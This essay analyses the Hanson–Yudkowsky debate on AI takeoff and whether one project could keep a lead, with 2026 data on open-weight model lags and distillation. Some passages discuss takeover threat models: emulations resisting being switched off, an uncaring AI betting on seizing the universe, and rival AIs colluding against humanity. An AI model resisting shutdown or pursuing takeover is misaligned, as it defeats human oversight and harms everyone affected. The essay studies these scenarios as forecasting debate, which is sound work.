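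Shulman made a better argument the next day, about the emulations that Hanson expected owners to evict from their hardware for not paying rent. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, work in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language comes into use, and copies of Bob, who knows it, can do the work for less. The Alices can see that Google will soon switch them off. Hanson's peaceful ending then fails whether or not the owners can control them. If the Alices resist, and other emulations who expect the same treatment help them, the owners may lose everything. If the owners can reliably make them submit, somebody could use the same methods to build an obedient force and take over the world.

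Hanson looked for a position in between. He wrote that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also suggested that owners could promise obsolete emulations a cheap retirement at slow speed, fit the hardware with devices that disable it, or avoid keeping together copies that will become obsolete at the same time. Other copies of the same person could even own the hardware and "pull the plug". Such measures need not require a world dictatorship, since lenders already repossess cars without one.

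Shulman took this as a concession that the methods were powerful. He asked what probability Hanson would give to a secret government project with a six-month lead. Hanson asked for the detailed model behind the fear instead of giving a number. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

Hanson's ending requires emulations docile enough to accept eviction but not united enough to seize power for themselves or an owner. This is quite believable, since most employees accept being laid off and very few would join a coup. But if a project can choose its workers for shared aims and keep those aims from drifting, the same economy can end in a takeover.

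### A one-day lead

Yudkowsky tried the reverse experiment on 27 November in "Total Nano Domination". He began with many evenly matched competitors, as Hanson would have, and asked whether they would stay evenly matched.

The first half supports Hanson's view. Engineers had used computers to improve computers for decades, and no country had taken over the world that way. Nanotechnology, by which Yudkowsky meant machines that build things atom by atom, might look more dangerous, because if a hundred groups are trying to build a factory that copies itself and one succeeds a week early, its factories could multiply enormously in that week. But Yudkowsky pointed out that factories are no use for conquest without designs for weapons, and that self-copying is a matter of degree. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. With 25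 countries working on the problem and sharing some results, none would suddenly have the complete machine.

Yudkowsky then added emulations to a world that already has computers built atom by atom. The winner of the race leads by only one day, during which its emulations can do useful research while everyone else's still have seizures and memory lapses. The winner's emulations start at 10,000 times human speed and spend their time improving themselves. Yudkowsky supposed that they might reach 100,000 times human speed in an hour and a million times in another hour. The last row of the table assumes that they then get no faster.

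| Part of the one-day lead | Speed compared with a human | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 times | 1.1 years |
| Second hour | 100,000 times | 11.4 years |
| Remaining 22 hours | 1,000,000 times | about 2,500 years |

Even if they stayed at 10,000 times human speed, they would experience the day as 27 years. A laboratory experiment that takes a day would feel just as long to them, so the argument works best for improvements they can test on their own computers.

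A one-day lead gives an emulation running at human speed one day of thinking. In Miller's version of the scenario, the first emulation runs at a tenth of human speed, so the same lead gives it only the equivalent of 2.4 hours. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that if emulations arrive while computers are still too slow to run them quickly, "this whole scenario is averted".

The ending thus depends on whether very fast hardware is already available when the first emulation works. Hanson named nearly the same condition two days later. He thought that if scanning and brain modelling were ready first, emulations would displace workers gradually as computers got cheaper. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers already cost far less than human wages, one group could suddenly gain "enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit".

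A second example in the post starts from a smaller lead. Every country has emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, and one country finds a way to make its own run 50% faster, fifty minutes before the others do. Fifty minutes is nearly a year to emulations at the original speed, and the faster ones get almost half a year more. If they use that time to find two more improvements of the same size, they will be running at 33,750 times human speed when their rivals reach 15,000. In 2008, such a laboratory result might make the technology news and then disappear, because using it required a new factory. Yudkowsky argued more generally that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own manufacturing and research.

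Yudkowsky described two conditions that could prevent a takeover. If the competitors shared everything, they would stay level, although each would have to trust that none of the others was keeping a technique secret. If most of each group's progress came from outside, a private advantage would not compound very far. He also said he did not believe in the scenario, because he expected somebody to use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI first. The scenario still answers the complaint that he could reach a takeover only by leaving out competitors.

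### Total war or winner takes all

Hanson's response, "Total Tech Wars", was partly about how such stories affect the people who hear them. New technology always helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race, and then describe the race as a total war in which neither side will settle for less than complete victory. He wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Governments had already wasted a lot of money on technological races that somebody told them they had to win. Hanson wanted to know what, apart from its size, made emulation different from other large technologies.

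Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and said he would have called the situation "winner take all", which describes a technology without implying that anyone wants to fight. He distinguished three cases. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares. It may be steeper, so that one competitor wins if they hoard their discoveries but not if they share them. Or it may contain "upward cliffs", so that someone eventually gets the option of taking over no matter how much everyone has shared. A belief in total war can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He thought that nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and that AI belonged in the third.

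This limits Hanson's warning, but Yudkowsky had to prove that the cliff exists. He then described the choice facing an AI that does not care about people and has gained a decisive lead. Sharing and trading would bring it 10 units of whatever it wants, and taking over the universe would bring 1,000. Even if a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, the attempt would be the better bet whenever the chance of success was above 1%.

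The figure of 1% assumes that the AI values 1,000 units a hundred times as much as 10. On 5 December Hanson argued that long competition favours creatures with logarithmic preferences, which value each doubling of their resources equally. Such a creature would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing. Shulman thought instead that evolution could favour creatures that value a 1% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed 1% of it. An AI that people design might have either kind of preference, or neither.

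In "Singletons Rule OK", on 30 November, Yudkowsky asked why Hanson objected so strongly to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. This could be an AI, a world government or a system that obeys a majority vote. Yudkowsky instead feared a world without a singleton, in which rival powers would spend their wealth on defence and race to use up the stars, and nobody could stop a sadist who owned a star system full of captive minds. He took part of this picture from Hanson's papers on space colonisation.

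Hanson answered that he might not mind a singleton if he could choose what kind it was, but he feared the war that creating one might require. Announcing that you are building an AI to take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson then compared the world to an ant under someone's foot. The person may not think of stepping on the ant as war, but could be badly hurt if they underestimate what it can do.

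Hanson's and Yudkowsky's fears affected which assumptions each wanted to examine first. Hanson asked what would make anybody fight, while Yudkowsky asked what would stop them. But neither man simply predicted what he wanted. Yudkowsky thought the AI most likely to take over would be a badly built one that destroyed everything people value, and Hanson said he was making no ethical claims for his emulation economy.

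### Accusations of bias

Hanson and Yudkowsky also each tried to explain why the other's story might seem more convincing than it should. On 26 November Hanson discussed an article in Science which reported that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time, space or social distance. In one experiment, students were more confident that a study would confirm its theory if they expected the study to take place later. In other experiments, people described outsiders more abstractly and credited them with more fixed characters. Hanson concluded that we are inclined to imagine history leading to a global conflict with "an alien united them", and to overlook the possibility of trillions of odd future creatures who mostly get along and enjoy ordinary pleasures.

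Yudkowsky pointed out that if people are too confident in a future with nine particular features, then probably at least one of the nine will be missing. It does not follow that all nine will be replaced by their opposites. Hanson's peaceful future also required many features to occur together. The research counts against his growth forecast too, because it found that people trust general trends more when they think about distant events.

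Hanson's comparison with "hockey-stick" business plans is more damaging. He imagined a firm that studies many models of demand for its product. In half of them demand grows slowly and the investors lose a million dollars, and in the rest it grows so fast that they make billions. The firm argues that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case makes it a good investment. The arithmetic is right, since a 0.1% chance of $2 billion is worth $2 million. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and the share of models in which demand explodes isn't evidence of how often this happens to real firms. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement will either flatline or blow up. Yudkowsky replied that most attempts at AI would indeed fail, but that Microsoft and Google exist. However, neither company outgrew the economy that supplied it.

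On 9 December Hanson cited a newspaper report on what he called the bad-guy bias, people's tendency to pay more attention to deliberate killings than to larger numbers of deaths from accidents or disease. Hanson thought this would make people worry too much about evil aliens and too little about unintended catastrophes. Yudkowsky agreed. He said people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they should have been asking how a well-intentioned project could go wrong. Yudkowsky already feared an accident, so the bias gave him no reason to change his mind.

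After describing how nanotechnology might arrive gradually and safely, Yudkowsky applied one such warning to his own story, reminding readers that he had built it from many details and that any of them could be wrong. He called these "burdensome details", and the idea has good experimental support.

### Why details persuade

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported experiments on how people judge the probability of two things happening together. In April 1982 they had asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might occur in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group judged an outcome by itself, and the other half judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. They answered on a nine-point scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or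 more". The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
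| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

An outcome in the right-hand column cannot be more probable than the one to its left, because the left-hand outcome includes every case on the right. Yet the forecasters rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. In an earlier post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

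Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank possible conclusions of a police investigation. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students thought it more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the conclusion added that he had done it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Motives make Shulman's and Hanson's accounts easier to believe for the same reason. Shulman's rulers seize power to stop others from seizing it first, and Hanson's firms cannot resist the revenue.

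To see how quickly details add up, suppose that Hanson's ending requires six things:

1. Emulations arrive before other human-level AI.
2. Several projects are close behind the leader.
3. Their methods leak.
4. Projects choose workers for profit and not for loyalty.
5. Governments let them sell what they make.
6. The emulations respect property.

If each of the six steps in Hanson's story has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A six-step story of Yudkowsky's with the same probabilities also has a 26% chance. The two stories cannot both happen, so the chance that one of them does is 52%, which leaves almost half the probability for futures that neither man described. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how a story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely.

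This method is also easy to abuse. Anyone can make a forecast look ridiculous by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, as though they were unrelated. For example, if one project really has a lead worth 27 years, rivals probably can't copy it in time. There may also be several routes to the same ending.

Yudkowsky used this last point to defend himself on 9 December. He cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money, or for love, or for revenge. Listing alternatives makes a case sound weak, although it makes guilt more probable. Yudkowsky had three arguments for a hard takeoff and thought that any one of them might be enough:

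- Computers will be doing the research that makes computers faster.
- Small differences in brain design made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees.
- An AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

If each of the three arguments has a 30% chance of being enough, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But all three depend on someone having built a capable AI that can improve its own design. If the chance of that is 50%, the total falls to 33%. A more serious problem is that all three are about speed and could apply to a dozen rival AIs, while Hanson's main objection was to the idea that one project would speed up alone.

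Yudkowsky's other defence was what he called an antiprediction, a forecast that sounds bold only because people give too much attention to one small set of possibilities. When a reporter asked an Australian about his chances in a new lottery, he said "Fifty–fifty", because he would either win or not. To such a person, "You won't win" sounds like a daring prediction. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake about how long an AI's rise would take. The range from a week to a century seemed narrow to him when counted in processor steps, so he thought the rise would probably take less than a week or more than a century.

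The comparison is weaker than it looks because we can count a lottery's possibilities by its fixed number of tickets, and time has no equivalent. Yudkowsky used a scale on which each tenfold increase counts equally, from the shortest time that means anything in physics to the age of the universe. The range from a week to a century takes up about 6% of that scale. But much of what an AI project depends on, such as hiring programmers, raising money and building chip factories, takes between a week and a century, so someone who starts from those activities will find the range quite wide. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that there was a lot of room to improve on the human brain, but he could not infer from this how quickly anyone would find the improvements.

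### Favouring a conclusion is not the same as being wrong

Hanson cautioned that a bias towards seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way". A story may persuade people for bad reasons and still be true. Before life began, for example, a story about a single molecule with an enormous future would have sounded absurd to any observer, but it would have been correct.

Each framing would also have led to wrong predictions in some past cases. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about what early humans might achieve, the sceptic also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything. By that reasoning, early humans should have traded ideas with chimpanzees, but they didn't, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. Someone who looked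 only at Engelbart's brilliant team in 1968 would have expected far too much of it.

A story's apparent coherence should therefore count for very little as evidence. Researchers can still test its assumptions, and the results won't depend on who tells the story. They can study whether copies of a mind keep the same aims, how much fast hardware is available when a new kind of AI first works, and how soon competitors reproduce a discovery.

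### The two forms in later forecasts

Paul Christiano revived the economic form in the late 2010s, along with some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His prediction is a clear test of speed, but because world output is a total, it could pass the test even if one company had produced most of the growth.

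Two well-known publications of 2025 differ in a similar way. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company month by month as each generation of its AI does more of the research that produces the next. The form is mostly Yudkowsky's, but competitors play a larger part than in his account. A Chinese company stays close behind, and in the darker of the two endings the American and Chinese AIs reach an agreement against humanity's interests. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2008, when he wrote that rival AIs "may come to their own compromise" and take over together.

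*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is closer to Hanson's story in form, though they expect much slower change than he did. They write about industries, regulators and users, and measure progress by how widely people adopt AI. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, so AI systems make about as few decisions in their account as the emulations do in Hanson's.

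## Whether one project could keep its lead

*Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) argued on 15 November that if a head start in tools for making tools could have let Engelbart's team displace the industrial economy, everyone else should have worried in the 1960s about whether the team was friendly. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the "two previous occasions" on which somebody had taken over the world. He said he was not thinking of farming or industry, so he presumably meant the first replicator and the first humans. Hanson pointed him to his own earlier argument that each new growth mode had produced less inequality than the one before. The next day, Hanson published a longer list of what makes a lead grow or shrink.

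### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how far the best would lead the second best, the average and the worst. The larger these gaps are, the more a firm should worry that it will not survive to compete in the next round.

| Widens the winner's lead | Narrows it |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with unequal resources | Competitors need inputs from each other, so a winner's suppliers gain too |
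| Earlier wins help a firm to win again | Firms learn about each other's work and copy the best of it |
| The first to seize a resource can defend it for much less than it is worth | Shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
| Firms work longer or spend more before anyone compares results | Antitrust rules stop a few firms from winning too much |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Each firm can adapt to a different niche and survive there |
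| Laws prevent firms from sharing information | Firms own parts of each other, so they share more (though they also mind losing less) |

More competitors tend to narrow the winner's lead over the runner-up but widen its lead over the average firm. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two firms will on average beat the other by 1.13 standard deviations and the overall average by 0.56. With ten firms, the best will on average beat the second best by 0.54 standard deviations and the overall average by 1.54.

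Yudkowsky agreed with every item in "Friendliness Factors", though he complained that the title confused a mind's power with its values. He added that competitors will end up further apart if their designs differ more, or if a winner's output quickly becomes its next input, which he called recursivity. He thought these two factors, together with the advantage that earlier wins bring, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart failed. He also noted that many people can use the same good design unless a patent prevents it, but an AI that seizes the internet's badly protected computers can keep other AIs off them.

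Yudkowsky's other additions were factors that would narrow the gap between competitors. Competitors share more when they want similar things and do not see the prize as all or nothing, so he thought Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate. Competitors will also end up more equal if they can make binding agreements to divide the proceeds. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list, but he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

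In Hanson's account, our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and early humans left behind the other apes, who could not copy them. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between rivals, and he expected this to continue. His forecast for AI depends on whether rival projects can copy one another as easily as neighbouring farmers did, or are as isolated as separate species.

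### Dreams of self-sufficiency

A project that needs nothing from outsiders can more easily keep its discoveries from them. On 27 November Hanson posted extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", his 1999 essay about why futurists so often imagine this kind of independence. Living cells make most of what they need, and small tribes were fairly self-sufficient. Modern people depend on strangers all over the world, and Hanson thought they had not fully accepted this. Futurists therefore imagine space colonies that supply themselves, although few people want to build such colonies even under the sea or in Antarctica, where it would be easier. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, imagined factories that would handle their own quality control, waste and errors.

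Hanson argued that a local takeoff requires the same kind of independence. Progress in one field would have to depend only on advances in that field, and a small group would have to be able to keep making enough of those advances to take over the world. He agreed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that small connected groups were too, and that they remained far ahead.

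Yudkowsky replied that automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still do the others, because the process cannot run at full speed until every step is automated. He nevertheless expected automation to increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing. Hanson pointed out that an automated factory can still buy parts from other automated factories. Yudkowsky gave ordinary computers as a counterexample. Although sending information cost very little, they typically did hard calculations on their own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised ones.

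This example is now out of date, because people routinely send hard problems to an AI developer's machines and pay by the amount of text. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese developer Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent to its newest model, and $10 per million that the model sent back.

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 with its software would not let anyone, even the Soviet Union, take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a long supply chain. He thought a factory that could copy itself, with a library of designs for surveillance and energy, might be enough because it would contain its own supply chain. AI developers in 2026 are more like the computer's owner, since they depend on other companies' chip factories. But they can improve their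 software on the chips they already have, so this dependence limits a sudden lead less than it limits a long one.

### Can AIs trade what they know?

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December, Yudkowsky explained why he expected an AI's gains to stay where they were made. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build other ideas on that concept, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned, and exchange between programs with different designs would be much harder. In 2008, someone writing a chess program could get a database of old games but could not buy another program's understanding of chess. It was easier to let the new program learn from the raw examples.

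Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade, because an AI can rewrite its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. General insights would be easier to trade. But an AI that understood a new algorithm well enough to build it into itself could already do AI research, and he expected a foom at roughly that point. Trade might therefore become easy too late to keep the competitors level.

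He also doubted that there would be an economy of specialised AIs, each with good sense in only one field. Doing biological research as a person does would, he argued, take a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too. He compared a mind limited to one field to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December that new technologies appear in great variety, including steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail, and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. Yudkowsky had based his argument partly on the incompatible designs he saw at conferences on general AI. Hanson thought this was to be expected of visionaries. He argued that companies that sell software try much harder to be compatible, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that build on each other's work.

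AI designs have since converged much as Hanson expected. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A developer who reads about a better way to train one transformer can usually try it on another. Yudkowsky had said that only a few algorithms were widely adopted, which is still roughly true, but the whole industry is now built on those few. Human researchers did most of the work of transferring methods between systems, so AIs did not have to understand one another's code.

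Yudkowsky was right that capable AIs would be broad. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first or second in tests of scientific work, physics, factual knowledge, 3D design and robotics. Hanson's 1999 essay had suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation.

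What a model has learned is harder to transfer than a design. It is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, which do not correspond between models trained separately. Averaging the weights of two models generally works only if the models began as copies and shared the early part of their training. Engineers can connect a model that processes images to one that processes text, but they have to train the connection. To teach a new model something, developers usually train it on the data, as Yudkowsky described.

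But Yudkowsky's two AIs would now share a language for describing apples, because developers train both on human writing. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text produced by another, even if the two have completely different designs. This takes computing time and may reproduce the first model's behavior without its internal workings, but it overcomes much of the barrier that Yudkowsky thought would keep gains local.

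Observers disagree about how much followers owe to distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming 佘宗明, 2026) reports that Chinese companies released no new flagship for two months after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Meanwhile, the American developer Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, three US security agencies acted against the practice, and OpenAI published a report on its own countermeasures. Some observers concluded that the Americans had removed the means by which Chinese companies were catching up. Then, in October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index from 12 points to 3. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own changes in architecture and training.

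She Zongming takes the new model as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the defences against distillation failed. Moonshot might have collected useful text before the defences were in place, or might have got further without them. She Zongming also points out that distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

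Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs learned to trade and shared improvements freely with one another, they might have no way of applying those improvements to human brains. People would then be "like a country that no one can invest in". Comparative advantage would not guarantee people work, because an AI might spend what felt to it like a year explaining a problem and then get a slow, unreliable answer. Copied brains could have the same trouble. So even if widespread leaks kept any one AI from pulling ahead of the others, AIs as a group could still pull ahead of people.

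### How far behind the followers are

Developers can share more than their AIs can, because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff, and sometimes publish entire models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or modify it, whereas the owner of a closed model only sells access. The time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one is therefore a useful measure of how fast abilities spread.

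*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

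Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry applies the same approach in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) counted the months between the first closed model to reach a given score on a test and the first open model to reach it. They made about 110 comparisons across 17 tests, using scores usually five percentage points apart. They found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

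| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, at release in July 2024 | 71 days |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, at release in January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release in 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, at release in December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
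| Barry | Cybersecurity, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Public tests, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Private tests, 2026 | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models have tuned them to the public questions, or have failed to remove those questions from the training data. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap on real work is larger still. But they may overstate the gap on private tests, because testers often run open models through outside companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. They also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, but their analysis predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which came much closer.

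The leading closed developers are closer to each other than to the open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day, 5 February 2026, that scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index. Google reached 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI reached 157.7 two weeks after that. These differences are smaller than the index's margins of error.

The autumn was similar. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was ahead on software engineering, 164. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week apart and nearly tied for first.

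However, a close race doesn't prove that ideas are leaking. Companies with similar budgets and staff and the same published methods would stay fairly close even if they told each other nothing. Hanson lists equal resources as a separate reason for a small lead. If equal resources keep the leaders together, one of them could pull away after acquiring much more computing power, even if its ideas kept leaking.

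### What the release dates leave out

All these measurements use models that the public can try. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's data list an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased and give no score for it. A foom like the one Yudkowsky described would start inside a project, possibly before anyone outside could test the system.

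Computing costs limit who can compete for first place, but following the leader seems to take much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 after training with about an eleventh of that. It also roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 with about one-ninetieth of the computing. Epoch calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, but only very large errors would remove the difference.

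Feedback from users may give the leaders another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on this feedback as the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate. A company with a better model attracts more users, whose feedback it can use to train the next one. This is the cumulative advantage on Hanson's list, and a rival cannot get it by downloading a model or reading a paper.

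### When a few months would be decisive

A lead of three or four months has not let any company take over the world so far. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky argued that even a day could be enough once the leader's machines did the research. Hanson asked whether this assumed a factory that could make nearly everything on site and double its output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky said the leader would need only about a cubic metre of extremely advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity, because the advantage came from thinking faster, not from producing more goods.

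A simple calculation shows what a follower would need to do to keep up. As an illustration only, suppose the leader gains a points a month on an index like Epoch's. A follower with no ideas of its own closes the gap, g, at a rate of m × g points a month by copying. Then

dg/dt = a − mg

The gap stops growing at a/m points, which puts the follower 1/m months behind. If a is 2 and m is 0.25, the follower ends up eight points, or four months, behind, the same as Epoch's average for open-weight models in 2026.

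| Speed of research and copying | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| Both as in the example | 8 | 4 months |
| Research ten times faster, copying unchanged | 80 | 4 months |
| Both ten times faster | 8 | 12 days |

In the middle row, the follower is still only four months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large, at eighty points. That is more than twice the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026. Two projects could therefore remain as close in time as they are now while becoming vastly unequal in ability. If AI speeds up copying as much as discovery, the gap in ability stays the same. A follower whose own AI makes discoveries would do better than the table suggests.

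Copying may speed up, because an AI that can do original research should also be able to reproduce a published result or work out how a rival's product was made. But a follower still needs time and enough computers to train its model. The leader could also reveal less. Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model, and a discovery made by AIs inside one company need not pass through people who publish papers or change jobs. Copies with shared aims, like those in Shulman's scenario, might leak less than any human staff. Hanson would answer that the leader would lose its customers through secrecy, but an AI that greatly speeds up research might be worth more to its owner than the income from selling it.

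The leading laboratories' models have not yet replaced human researchers in every kind of research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Competition between laboratories up to December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how a race would go if AIs did all the research.

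If research were speeding up and copying were not, open-weight models would fall behind much faster in points than in months. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI put them three months and about seven points behind, and in 2026 they were four months and eight points behind. These two averages do not show that pattern.

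## What makes AI better, and whether AI can supply it alone

A project that uses its own AI to do research can leave its rivals behind only if that AI can supply most of what makes AI better. If progress depends on a few deep insights into how a mind should work, a capable system might find them by thinking, on computers it already has. If progress comes mainly from stored knowledge, hardware and many small fixes, the system must get much of what it needs from the outside world, where its rivals can get it too. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first view and Hanson towards the second.

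A made-up example shows how much a project's lead could depend on the number of insights needed. Suppose AI must become a million times better, on some agreed scale, to far exceed human ability. If that takes ten equal insights, each makes the AI about four times better, and a project that keeps one of them secret is four times ahead. If it takes ten thousand equal improvements, each adds 0.14%, and a project would have to keep about five hundred of them secret to be even twice as good as its rivals.

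### Insights, content and hardware

In December 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were needed. He also thought that a human-level mind might run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, if somebody knew how to write it. The two guesses support each other. If the hardware was already more than sufficient, the main obstacle was not knowing how to write the program, and whoever worked that out would immediately have much more computing power than the program needed. A small team could succeed without a large company's budget.

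Hanson separated a mind's architecture, the basic design by which it learns and thinks, from its content, the knowledge it has accumulated. He accepted that architecture can affect growth, but doubted that researchers would soon find a design that made such a large difference. He also doubted that a single quantity he called "smarts" could sum up most of what different AIs can do. He thought progress owed more to content and hardware than to architecture.

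Yudkowsky attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a better brain design, while Hanson attributed it to a one-time gain that came when our ancestors became able to pass on enough of what they learned for knowledge to accumulate. An AI trained on human knowledge already has that gain, so on Hanson's account we should not expect it to make another jump of the same kind.

After the 2011 debate at Jane Street, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into architecture are. He left out the general advantages of machines, such as fast chips and code that a program can edit. Every AI team has those, so they cannot put one team ahead of another.

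### Cyc and EURISKO

Hanson and Yudkowsky both appealed to the work of Douglas Lenat, who had worked on EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules, before moving to Cyc, which stored facts. EURISKO scored its rules of thumb by how useful they had been, and applied them to one another and to the problem at hand. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for EURISKO's win in a space-battle game, and the program 40%.

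Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as the nearest thing yet to recursive self-improvement, and thought that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied on 1 December in "I Heart Cyc". Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a program knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc's code as "just scaffolding" for its content.

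Hanson argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving AI yet should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. If people overrated architecture, they also overrated the chance that better architecture would cause a foom. Hanson admitted that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, which gave little hope of human-level AI soon.

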